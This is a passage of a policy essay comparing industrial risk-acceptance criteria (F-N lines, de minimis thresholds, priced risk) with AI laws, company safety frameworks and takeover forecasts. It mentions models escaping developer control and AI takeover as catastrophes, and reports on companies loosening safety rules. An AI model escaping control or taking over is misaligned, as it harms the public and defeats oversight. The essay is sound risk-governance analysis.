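In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith gives a reason to ignore risks below some threshold probability. A stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war that will kill billions of people if he refuses. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if it has even a one in a billion chance of being genuine, refusing causes several expected deaths, so someone who minimises expected deaths has to hand over the wallet. A criterion line would also rule out refusing, since a one in a billion chance of killing eight billion people is 800 times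 the extended British limit. A de minimis threshold of one in 100 million would let the man ignore the threat and keep his wallet.

The result of applying such thresholds can depend on how the risks are divided. Smith imagines someone about to drill into a wall that has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing blue asbestos and the same chance of containing brown. With a threshold of 1 in 15,000, the person could ignore each kind, even though the total chance of asbestos, 1 in 10,000, is above the threshold. The operator who splits one accident into ten variants to satisfy Farmer's limit exploits the same flaw.

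*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2020) gives an extreme example of ignoring small risks. A person who is certain to die could die in any of a billion slightly different ways, each with a chance of one in a billion. Someone who ignored every one of these risks would ignore a certain death. Adding up all the small risks before comparing them with the threshold would solve this, but people with limited time and information cannot list them all. Hong Kong partly applies this solution by requiring analysts to check the combined frequency of omitted accidents, which works because a fuel depot can fail in only a limited number of ways.

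In *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle* (2022), Aven and Seif defended the principle as useful in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren replied in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022) that the principle has problems whether people apply it to risks one at a time or all together. Adler takes a position in between. For a decision-maker with unlimited time and perfect honesty, Adler finds no moral theory that justifies ignoring a risk merely because it is small. Real officials have to save effort, so some thresholds are probably justified as shortcuts, but nobody has a good way to tell which. This defence is weakest when the possible loss is greatest, because a risk to eight billion lives justifies spending a lot of an official's time.

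Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal, rather than those that are merely improbable. An outcome is abnormal if, given the evidence, it would need a special explanation. Under this rule, a driver going to buy painkillers may ignore the chance of killing someone, because something would have to go badly wrong first. But nobody may expose a stranger to a lottery in which one ticket in a billion means death, even if that risk is lower than the driver's, because drawing that ticket would need no more explanation than drawing any other.

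Applied to catastrophes, this would treat some cases differently even if their probabilities were similar. If a strangelet killed everyone, physicists would have to explain why so much established theory was wrong, so they might be entitled to ignore that possibility. An accidental infection in a virus laboratory would need no such explanation, so the laboratory's operators would have to consider what might follow, however low they estimated the probability to be. The Hong Kong court applied a somewhat similar test to fuel tanks when it considered whether the accident had happened at comparable facilities.

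Stefánsson and Lundgren object that no rule should let us ignore the most extreme outcomes. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers with the example of a shopper whose route passes some diplomatic buildings. The shopper might collide with an envoy's car and so prevent negotiations that would have averted a nuclear war. If extreme outcomes always counted, this remote possibility could matter more than distance or prices in choosing where to buy groceries. Smith is right that everyday decisions have to ignore some extreme outcomes. But regulators have no scale for measuring abnormality, so a project's operator and its opponents could each claim that the evidence supports them.

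### What a line leaves out

A criterion line also takes no account of what a project is for. Standard cost-benefit analysis does, by multiplying the expected deaths that a safety measure would prevent by a value per life and comparing the result with the measure's cost. The American judge Richard Posner applied this method to human extinction. He valued each of 12 billion lives at $28 million, a deliberately high figure meant to reflect the horror of the event, which put the loss at $336 quadrillion.

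At Posner's price, removing a one in a billion yearly chance of extinction is worth $336 million a year. The figure falls to $280,000 for a risk exactly on the extended British line and to $336 for a risk at Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵. If future people do not count, Kent's limit could therefore forbid a valuable experiment over a risk that society should pay almost nothing to remove. Counting Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives at the same price raises the value of removing that risk to $2.8 billion a year. Whether the strictest limits are reasonable therefore depends mainly on the value given to future people.

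A project's benefits can also include lower risks from other sources. A hypothetical vaccine laboratory with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of releasing a virus that kills a million people would be 1,000 times over the British line. Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance of a respiratory pandemic with at least a million deaths at 6.3%. If the laboratory's vaccines reduced that chance by one hundredth of its value, they would remove 63 times as much risk as the laboratory added. A regulator who applied the line to the laboratory alone would close it and so increase the total risk.

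Rules that give absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe have a similar defect. Stefánsson (2019) proved in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that two plausible versions of the principle are difficult to reconcile with trading any catastrophic risk against ordinary goods. Yet people make such trades whenever they fly between continents, because they might carry a new disease. A regulator could instead judge each project on its net effect on risk, but the laboratory would then have a reason to exaggerate the pandemics it prevents as well as to understate its accidents. Its vaccines also may not protect the people it endangers. Before the laboratory opened, officials would need evidence for the claimed reduction in risk that was at least as good as the evidence for the accident rate.

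## What do AI laws and company rules use in place of an F-N limit?

HSE's limit for industrial sites starts from the rule that an accident killing 50 or more people must not be more frequent than 1 in 5,000 per year. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models enacted in September 2025, uses a similar threshold to define a catastrophic risk, which is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. But the law gives no maximum frequency for such incidents, so it doesn't provide the anchor point needed to draw a criterion line.

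Other American AI laws and the companies' own safety rules mostly have the same form. They describe a harm serious enough to need attention, then leave the company to test what its models can do and choose safeguards to match.

### What state laws count as a catastrophe

SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists three ways a model could cause a catastrophe: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The harm has to come from one incident, so the definition covers an incident that kills 51 people but not ten incidents that kill 40 each.

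A catastrophic risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no numerical threshold for "material". A 1 in 100 chance of an incident with 60 deaths means 0.6 expected deaths, and a 1 in a million chance of an incident with 6 billion deaths means 6,000. A company could argue that the second risk is too remote to be material, although it is 10,000 times larger in expected deaths. If both risks are material, the law puts them in the same class. The British line would require the second event to be 100 million times rarer than the first, and the Dutch line 10¹⁶ times rarer.

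The omission makes more sense given that the definition determines which risks a company has to deal with, not how much risk it may take, and a minimum of 50 deaths includes every larger event. A developer with a covered model and yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that sets out the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it then applies. The developer must follow that framework and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, while the government checks their claims and gathers evidence for later laws.

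This arrangement produces information about risk but does not limit the risk. A company that published lenient thresholds and kept to them would comply. The legislature's findings mention care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but the duties that follow are the same whether the possible death toll is 60 or six billion.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a company breaks its own framework. The governor signed this final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. An earlier text from the New York State Senate set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, as did a draft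 of SB 53, according to a bill analysis from the California State Assembly. Halving that threshold extended the definition to smaller disasters, but the largest ones were already covered.

The earlier version of New York's act would also have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That was closer to a limit than anything in the final act, although it set no number for "unreasonable" either.

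In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law that closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of these models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised in its framework, but the law sets no maximum frequency for deadly events against which to compare the risk.

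In November 2026, Moses wrote in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) that California has no substantive standard that a model must meet before release. A day later, the state government published proposals to change this. Under the proposals, described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to companies. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. These powers would resemble HSE's power to stop a dangerous plant, but the announcement does not specify how likely a disaster would have to be before the state used them.

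### The companies' own figures

OpenAI uses two definitions of serious harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, sets the threshold at the legal figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion. The *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy from April 2025, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. However, an attack that kills 5,000 people and human extinction still fall in the same class under this definition.

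Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, gave almost the same examples of a catastrophe: thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

In practice, the companies base their decisions on capabilities rather than on these death tolls. OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, applies to a model that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet this description. *Path to Astra* says that the model therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI could apply this rule without estimating how often someone would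 misuse Astra or how many people an attack would kill.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". The framework gives no figure for an acceptable level, so an outsider cannot tell whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic would be acceptable.

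### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the practice of older industries because it requires signatories to explain how they decide that a risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each of the main systemic risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and it may also include estimates of risk. It must justify why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and withhold the model if the risk is too high.

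The Code also calls for an estimate of the probability and severity of each harm, but the estimate may be in words instead of numbers. The Code doesn't state what probability is acceptable for a given death toll. Two companies could therefore comply while accepting risks that differ a thousandfold, if each could justify its choice to the European Commission's AI Office. British operators also have to justify their decisions under the ALARP principle, but their risks must first be below a limit set by HSE.

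One of the Code's rules deals with the open-ended top class by requiring every series of tiers to include at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI's cyber tiers under the *Frontier Governance Framework* end at Tier 3, whose description closely matches the Critical threshold that Astra met. OpenAI would presumably have to add a fourth tier, and then a fifth when a later model reaches the fourth. The rule keeps a company from running out of tiers, but a new tier describes greater ability, and nobody has to say how many more deaths that ability could lead to.

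American bills define catastrophe by deaths and dollars, while the EU also counts disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental damage, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. HSE acknowledged decades ago that counting deaths leaves out much of what people fear from a disaster. Including more kinds of harm addresses this, but makes it harder to place a disaster on an F-N graph.

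| Rule | Harm that counts | Permitted frequency |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, industrial sites (2001), for comparison | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 per year |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | The same | None |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion | "Acceptable levels", without a number |
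| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
| Anthropic, first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Severe harm, judged through capability levels | None |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Systemic risks, including harms other than deaths | The company sets and justifies its own criteria |

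### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, gave the first full account of what these rules leave out. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be, while a capability threshold is a limit on what a model may be able to do before it needs more safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and they could use either kind. Companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds, and Koessler and colleagues found it unclear whether these keep the risk at an acceptable level.

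The paper favors risk thresholds in principle. A company that has to write down the probability of harm it will accept will find it harder to persuade itself later that a profitable model is safe enough. It can spend its safety budget consistently, because the risks of a cyberattack and a pandemic are measured on the same scale. It can also change its safeguards as the technology changes, because the threshold limits the risk without specifying how to reduce it. Thresholds in other industries usually consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity, which can be plotted on an F-N diagram. The paper includes such a diagram as an illustration but does not propose a line for AI.

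The main objection to a risk limit is that nobody can estimate the risks well. A limit also doesn't account for AI's large benefits, and it gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using the limit indirectly. A company, or preferably a regulator, first decides what risk is acceptable. Analysts then model the steps from an AI capability to a disaster, and use the model to find the capability at which the risk would become too high. That capability becomes the threshold that the company tests for.

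Suppose, for example, that a company adopts the British line for attacks that kill 1,000 people, which allows one in 100,000 per year. Its analysts believe that two groups a year try to make a biological weapon of that power. The AI model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 200,000. By the rule of three, confirming that directly would take 600,000 attempts without a success. The company instead tests something easier to measure, such as whether the model helps novices fix mistakes in a laboratory procedure. No experiment can settle how much help with laboratory work corresponds to a 1 in 200,000 chance of a successful attack, so someone still has to judge that.

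Capability thresholds don't require this calculation, but capability is only one part of the risk. A model that anybody can download is more dangerous than an equally capable one that only ten vetted scientists can use. The risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how well a city could respond to an outbreak.

The practical advantage of capability thresholds is that a company can act on them before it is sure a model has crossed one. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. The same rule would be much stricter for a risk threshold, because a company can rarely rule out a one in a million chance of a disaster and so would have to treat almost every model as over the limit.

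The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, likewise favoured capability thresholds in 2025, because the disasters in question have too little history for anyone to estimate their likelihood reliably. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argues for "good, not perfect" thresholds set before the harm occurs, and proposes some for eight kinds of risk, from weapons to discrimination and economic disruption. This advice fits how HSE began, by taking its anchor point from a ministerial judgement about Canvey Island rather than from a theory of how much risk is acceptable. But the ministers had a study of a particular site, and HSE could revise its number without a disaster that killed millions happening first.

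### Have AI thresholds slipped?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argue that AI companies have lowered safety standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) begins with Cold War risk analyses, which led to limits that society came to accept for nuclear plants and military systems. Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of replacing the methods and terms of safety engineering with vaguer ones. They argue that talk of an arms race and of speculative threats to humanity then helps justify looser limits, especially for military uses, without any democratic decision about how many deaths are tolerable.

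Their case is strongest when AI becomes part of a system that already has a limit. If a language model helps to fly an airliner, the aviation rule of one in a billion per flight hour should apply to it as it does to a pump. Their case is weaker for a chatbot that might help someone make a virus. No regulator had set a limit on how often a general source of information may contribute to a mass killing, so there was no earlier standard for the companies to fall below.

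However, the companies have loosened some of their own rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it rated "high risk" if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". That change is smaller than it sounds, because the old rating already took account of safeguards. Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, which is harder to excuse. OpenAI attached conditions, including that adjusting its rules must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. HSE's line has no exception for a chemical company whose competitor already exceeds it. Anthropic made a comparable retreat in February 2026, when it dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards ready.

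OpenAI has also adopted stricter measures. After Astra came close to the Critical level, the company began rewriting its framework and added monitoring that takes about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But whether a standard becomes stricter or looser, the company that has to meet it also writes it.

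*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) supports part of the criticism. In standard risk management, an organisation first decides how much risk is acceptable, then analyses the risks and compares them with that level. The review finds that emerging AI practices often diverge from established frameworks and may even undermine them. It separates problems that lack a scientific consensus from those caused by a company departing from established methods or failing to carry out agreed practices.

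Estimating the chance that a model contributes to a pandemic is an unsolved scientific problem. A legislature doesn't have to solve it before deciding how small that chance should be. It could require now that AI-assisted attacks with a million deaths be rarer than a stated frequency, even if no company could yet prove that it met the requirement.

The usual reply is that no one should be bound by a number that can't be checked. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Insurers can calculate the chance of a car crash from millions of similar cases, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics. Human extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published probabilities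 as personal judgements expressed as numbers.

They are right that such a judgement is a poor basis for closing a company, but it is an equally poor basis for letting the company proceed. If nobody can estimate the risk, OpenAI cannot know that its models are within "acceptable levels" either, and the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. In nuclear regulation the operator has it, and must make a safety case before its plant gets a licence. Under SB 53, a developer may release a model without the state's approval. Koessler and colleagues take a middle course, in which estimates inform decisions without settling them and count for more as they improve.

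### AI forecasts and the extended British line

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He gave no percentage. If "high" meant only 10%, the average risk would be 3.5% a year. If a takeover killed everyone, that risk would be 28 billion times what the British line allows for eight billion deaths (1.25 × 10⁻¹² per year).

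An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. In 2023, Christiano published estimates of a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most people would die because of one. The N axis of an F-N graph counts deaths, so it would show only the second risk. If people lived on under machines they could not control, the catastrophe might involve no deaths, and a criterion line would not cover it.

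Forecasts for the whole century are easier to compare. The next table spreads each of them evenly over its period. Toby Ord's figure is from *The Precipice* (2020) and covers the permanent loss of human potential as well as extinction. The AI researchers' figure is the median answer to a 2023 survey question about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment in the next 100 years. The figures for experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) are median estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100, from a 2022 tournament. The sceptical figure comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who has put the risk below 0.01%, less than that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. He gave no period, so the table uses a century.

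| Forecast | Stated chance | Yearly equivalent | Times over the British line | Compared with the US dam floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020) | 10% in 100 years | 1 in 950 | 840 million | 1,100 times over |
| AI researchers (2023) | 5% in 100 years | 1 in 1,900 | 410 million | 510 times over |
| Tournament experts (2022) | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 310 million | 390 times over |
| Superforecasters (2022) | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | 39 million | 49 times over |
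| LeCun | Below 0.01% | Below 1 in a million | Up to 800,000 | At or below the floor |

Most people would find the yearly chance of one in a million in the last row reassuring, but it is almost a million times higher than the extended British line allows. LeCun's comparison with an asteroid, taken literally, would still put AI over the line, because the yearly chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs is itself thousands of times too high. AI meets the line only if its chance of causing extinction this century is below one in eight billion. Arguments often turn out to contain mistakes, so few arguments about a new technology could support such confidence.

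Ord's and LeCun's figures are therefore both classed as "intolerable" under the line, although they differ by a factor of at least 1,000. The fourth column divides every forecast by the same number, so it keeps them in order but adds no information. A government would also learn little from the line about whether a safeguard had made enough difference. If a new method of controlling AI cut the researchers' figure a thousandfold, the risk would still be 410,000 times over the limit and still be classed as "intolerable".

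Even if each company had its own F-N line and ten companies shared the superforecasters' estimate equally, each would exceed its line by a factor of almost four million.

Forecasts for different death tolls suggest that the excess grows with the size of the disaster. The tournament also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters gave this a 2.13% chance by 2100, and the experts 12%. Between 800 million and eight billion deaths, the two groups' forecasts imply slopes of about -0.75 and -0.62, both shallower than the British slope of -1. In the 2008 Oxford survey, the median answer for AI was 5% both for more than a billion deaths and for extinction, so the curve is flat over that range. Participants apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably go on to kill everyone. If they are right, most of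 the expected deaths come from the largest disasters, which a 50-death definition does not separate from smaller ones.

Such a forecast also differs from the frequency of an industrial accident. A 5% chance over a century might describe a danger that stays the same every year, as assumed in the table. Or the forecaster might see a 5% chance that nobody will learn to control advanced AI, which would make disaster nearly certain, and a 95% chance that the problem is manageable. On the second reading, the risk falls mostly in the years when companies first build such systems, so spreading it over a century understates it for those years. Evidence from that period could also move the estimate close to zero or one. An F-N curve for a chemical plant averages over accidents that can recur, but humanity would find out only once which of the two cases it was in.

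## Which extensions could be defended?

Suppose that a virus laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills a billion people. Its owners reduce that chance to 1 in a million, so expected deaths fall from 100,000 a year to 1,000. But the British line, extended to a billion deaths, allows a chance of only 10⁻¹¹ per year, so the laboratory fails both before and after the improvement. Under this rule, the owners gain nothing from spending on safety unless they can reduce the original risk by a factor of ten million.

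A limit for catastrophes should reflect an improvement as large as this one. It should also give one number, so that two officials with the same evidence reach the same verdict. An operator should be able to show that it complies with the limit, and whoever sets the limit needs the authority to do so for the people at risk.

Regulators and researchers have used or proposed six designs that might extend to events of this size. The table applies each one to the laboratory, using assumptions explained in the rest of the section.

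| Design | Limit or charge | Original laboratory (1 in 10,000) | Safer laboratory (1 in a million) | How an operator could show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British line, continued | 10⁻¹¹ per year | 10 million times over | 100,000 times over | No known way |
| Hong Kong's vertical cut-off | 10⁻⁹ per year | 100,000 times over | 1,000 times over | By making such a death toll impossible |
| Frequency floor with scrutiny | 10⁻⁶ per year | 100 times over | At the floor, so officials review it | Perhaps, with a very strong safety argument |
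| 0.1% of the natural rate | 1 in 33 million to 1 in 2 million per year | 200 to 3,300 times over | 2 to 33 times over | Harder than for the floor |
| Expected harm, priced | $28 million per expected death | $2.8 trillion a year | $28 billion a year | By paying, once someone has estimated the risk |
| Limit on escapes of the virus | 1 escape in 1,000 years | 1 in 10 years, 100 times over | At the limit | By counting escapes at many laboratories |

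### Continuing the line or cutting it off

The best precedent for extending an industrial limit line to larger death tolls is the British Task Force's judgement on asteroids. The method gives a single number once someone has chosen an anchor point, a slope and the activity that the limit covers. The main objection is that every serious catastrophic risk is so far above the line that the method always gives the same result.

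A regulator could soften this by publishing how many times over the limit each project is. The laboratory's owners could then show that they had reduced their risk from ten million times the limit to 100,000 times. But with a limit line of slope -1, that multiple is expected deaths divided by 0.01, so the regulator would be measuring expected harm in an unfamiliar unit.

A vertical cut-off forbids any credible chance of an accident that kills more than a set number of people. In Hong Kong, an operator can meet it by storing less chlorine, without having to prove that such an accident would be extremely rare. A laboratory could likewise comply by not working on viruses that spread between people.

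The closest equivalent for AI is a ban on systems above some level of ability. In October 2025, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and some 800 others signed a letter calling for such a ban, according to an interview with Russell, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign.

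A cut-off is hardest to defend where nobody can measure the largest possible death toll. A virus or a piece of software can copy itself, so the amount released does not limit the number of deaths as it does for a tonne of chlorine. The rule then depends on whether a catastrophe is "credible", which the two sides already dispute. A cut-off also ignores a project's benefits, as a criterion line does.

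### A floor with special scrutiny

American dam engineers stop tightening their limit once it reaches one in a million per year, and some dam regulators have individually reviewed every dam below that level that could kill more than 1,000 people. Under such a rule, the owners' spending on safety changes the outcome, because the original laboratory is intolerable but the safer one goes to officials for individual review.

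The floor is also near the lowest frequency that a safety argument can support. Lower figures are hard to believe because the argument itself could be flawed. An operator with several independent arguments might defend 10⁻⁶, but nobody could defend 10⁻¹¹.

The main objection is that the floor ignores the death toll. At one in a million per year, the laboratory contributes a million times as many expected deaths as a dam that could kill 1,000 people, and only the reviewers' judgement can make up for the difference. The risks also add up, so 100 laboratories exactly at the floor would together be as dangerous as the original one.

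### A share of the natural background

A regulator could instead compare a new risk with the risks that people already face. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1986. Under its goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident, and a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying of cancer.

Applying such a rule to extinction requires knowing how often nature would end the human species. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated an upper limit from how long humans have survived, using the same reasoning as the rule of three. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower.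 At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance would be one in ten, which gives a tighter bound with less confidence.

Only survivors can collect such evidence, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked it for bias using several models of how long a lineage takes to produce scientists. If extinction rates were high, the few lineages that produced scientists would mostly have done so quickly, and those scientists would have a short history behind them. A long history is therefore still evidence of a low rate. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two. The correction is large only if scientists could hardly have appeared earlier than they did, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider implausible.

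| Evidence | Natural extinction rate per year | 0.1% of that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, near certainty | Below 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 14 million |
| 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, modest confidence | Below 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 87 million |
| 2 million years of the genus *Homo*, modest confidence | Below 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 870 million |
| 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, if only these threaten humans | About 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 billion |

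The possible limits differ by a factor of about 2,000, so the design does not yet give a single limit. Most figures in the middle column are also upper bounds, so a share of one may be far more than the same share of the true rate.

These limits apply to extinction. The laboratory could kill a billion people, and the closest comparison for that is a natural pandemic. The range in the first table comes from curves fitted to past epidemics and simulations, which imply one natural pandemic of that size every 2,000 to 33,000 years. The safer laboratory is close to the limit, and one more round of improvements might bring it below.

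The main objection is the one Kent made to the asteroid test, that a low background risk doesn't justify adding to it. A limit of 1 in 87 million per year for extinction still allows about 90 expected deaths a year, and people haven't agreed to that risk just because they also face asteroids. Small additions also accumulate, so a thousand projects that each added 0.1% of the natural risk would together double the risk.

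The background risk can also change for reasons unrelated to the project. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, gives an example involving the nuclear goals. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death rose from 5 in 10,000 in 2016 to 6.8 in 10,000 in 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. If regulators had updated their figure mechanically, reactors would have been allowed to pose 36% more risk. Someone therefore has to decide which causes of death to count, and White doubts that overdoses belong in the calculation.

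Man-made risks cause the same difficulty on a larger scale. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 was over four times their most cautious bound on the natural risk. If regulators counted such risks in the background, they would allow more dangerous projects as the world became more dangerous. The background therefore has to include only natural risks, even though people now face larger man-made ones.

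Starting from duties to future people gives a much stricter limit. Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, derives acceptable risks from three such duties: to be fair to future generations, to let humanity complete its unfinished business, and to keep future generations' options open. All the results are at or below 10⁻²⁰, not far from the 10⁻²² that Kent reached by counting future lives. If 10⁻²⁰ is read as a yearly chance, the natural risk of extinction is about three trillion times as high, even if only mass extinctions threaten humans. No government could bring the total risk below such a limit, and no operator could show that a project met it.

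In *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, Tonn and Stiefel (2014) consider what society should do when its estimates of extinction risk exceed an acceptable level. They describe patterns of upper and lower probabilities over 1,000 years and a range of actions society might take. With a graded response like this, society could treat the safer laboratory differently from the original one, even if both exceeded the limit.

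### Putting a price on the risk

Expected harm falls in proportion to the risk, so every reduction counts. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses it to explain why mathematicians might work on AI safety. If they lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. But a fall from 10% to 9.9% would not change whether the risk was acceptable under an extended criterion line.

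A regulator deciding whether to allow a project also has to compare the harm with the benefits. At Posner's price of $28 million per life, the safer laboratory is worth running if its annual benefits exceed its ordinary costs by more than $28 billion. The original laboratory's benefits would have to exceed its costs by more than $2.8 trillion a year.

The benefits of research are hard to estimate in advance. In 2012, scientists published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Supporters expected better surveillance and vaccines, while opponents feared that an accident would start a pandemic. The US government paused funding for such work and commissioned a study, which put numbers on the risks but could describe the benefits only in words.

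*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposed a way around this problem. Experts would estimate only the risk, convert it into money and add it to the cost of the research. Funders already weigh uncertain scientific benefits against costs, and the cost would now include the danger to the public. Insurers could set the price if the law made laboratories liable for accidents and required them to buy cover. Alternatively, a public body could estimate the risk and charge for it.

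At present, people who did not cause an accident often pay for it. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease spread from a site with badly maintained drains at Pirbright in England. Prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so the government, farmers and consumers bore the cost.

Insurance works less well as the possible disaster grows. At Posner's price per life, a billion deaths would cost $28 quadrillion, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that a global pandemic could bankrupt even the largest reinsurers. They suggest capping liability, as American law does for nuclear operators, who together must cover more than $10 billion beyond their individual insurance.

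A cap of that size would remove nearly all the incentive. If the laboratory's owners were liable for at most $10 billion, a fair premium would be $1 million a year for the original laboratory and $10,000 for the safer one. The improvements prevent 99,000 expected deaths a year but would save the owners only $990,000 a year in premiums, or $10 for each expected death prevented.

A central charge needs no cap, because the public body collects money for the risk whether or not anyone could pay for the disaster. It can also cover deliberate misuse, where a court would struggle to trace an attack to a published paper. But operators would press officials for low risk estimates. Officials would lose no money by giving in, whereas an insurer would.

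Even an accurate charge does not set a limit on the risk, because a company that expected to earn $3 trillion a year from the original laboratory could pay the charge and go ahead. Charging for a risk makes sense when money can compensate somebody, and it is harder to defend when fewer people could survive.

### Limits on earlier events

Nuclear regulators have a way to avoid measuring very rare deaths directly. They set benchmarks for two events that come earlier in an accident. One is damage to the reactor core, at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The other is a large release of radioactivity before people nearby can leave, at 1 in 100,000. NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007) explains how its staff connected these figures to the 0.1% goals:

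limit on the earlier event = limit on the harm / chance of the harm if the event happens

For the large release, the staff started from a yearly risk of accidental death of 5 in 10,000. A reactor may add a thousandth of that, or 5 in 10 million, to the yearly risk of an average person living within a mile. A study of the Surry plant in Virginia had found that such a person would have about a 3% chance of dying soon after the worst kind of early release. Dividing 5 × 10⁻⁷ by 0.03 gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, which the staff rounded down to 10⁻⁵.

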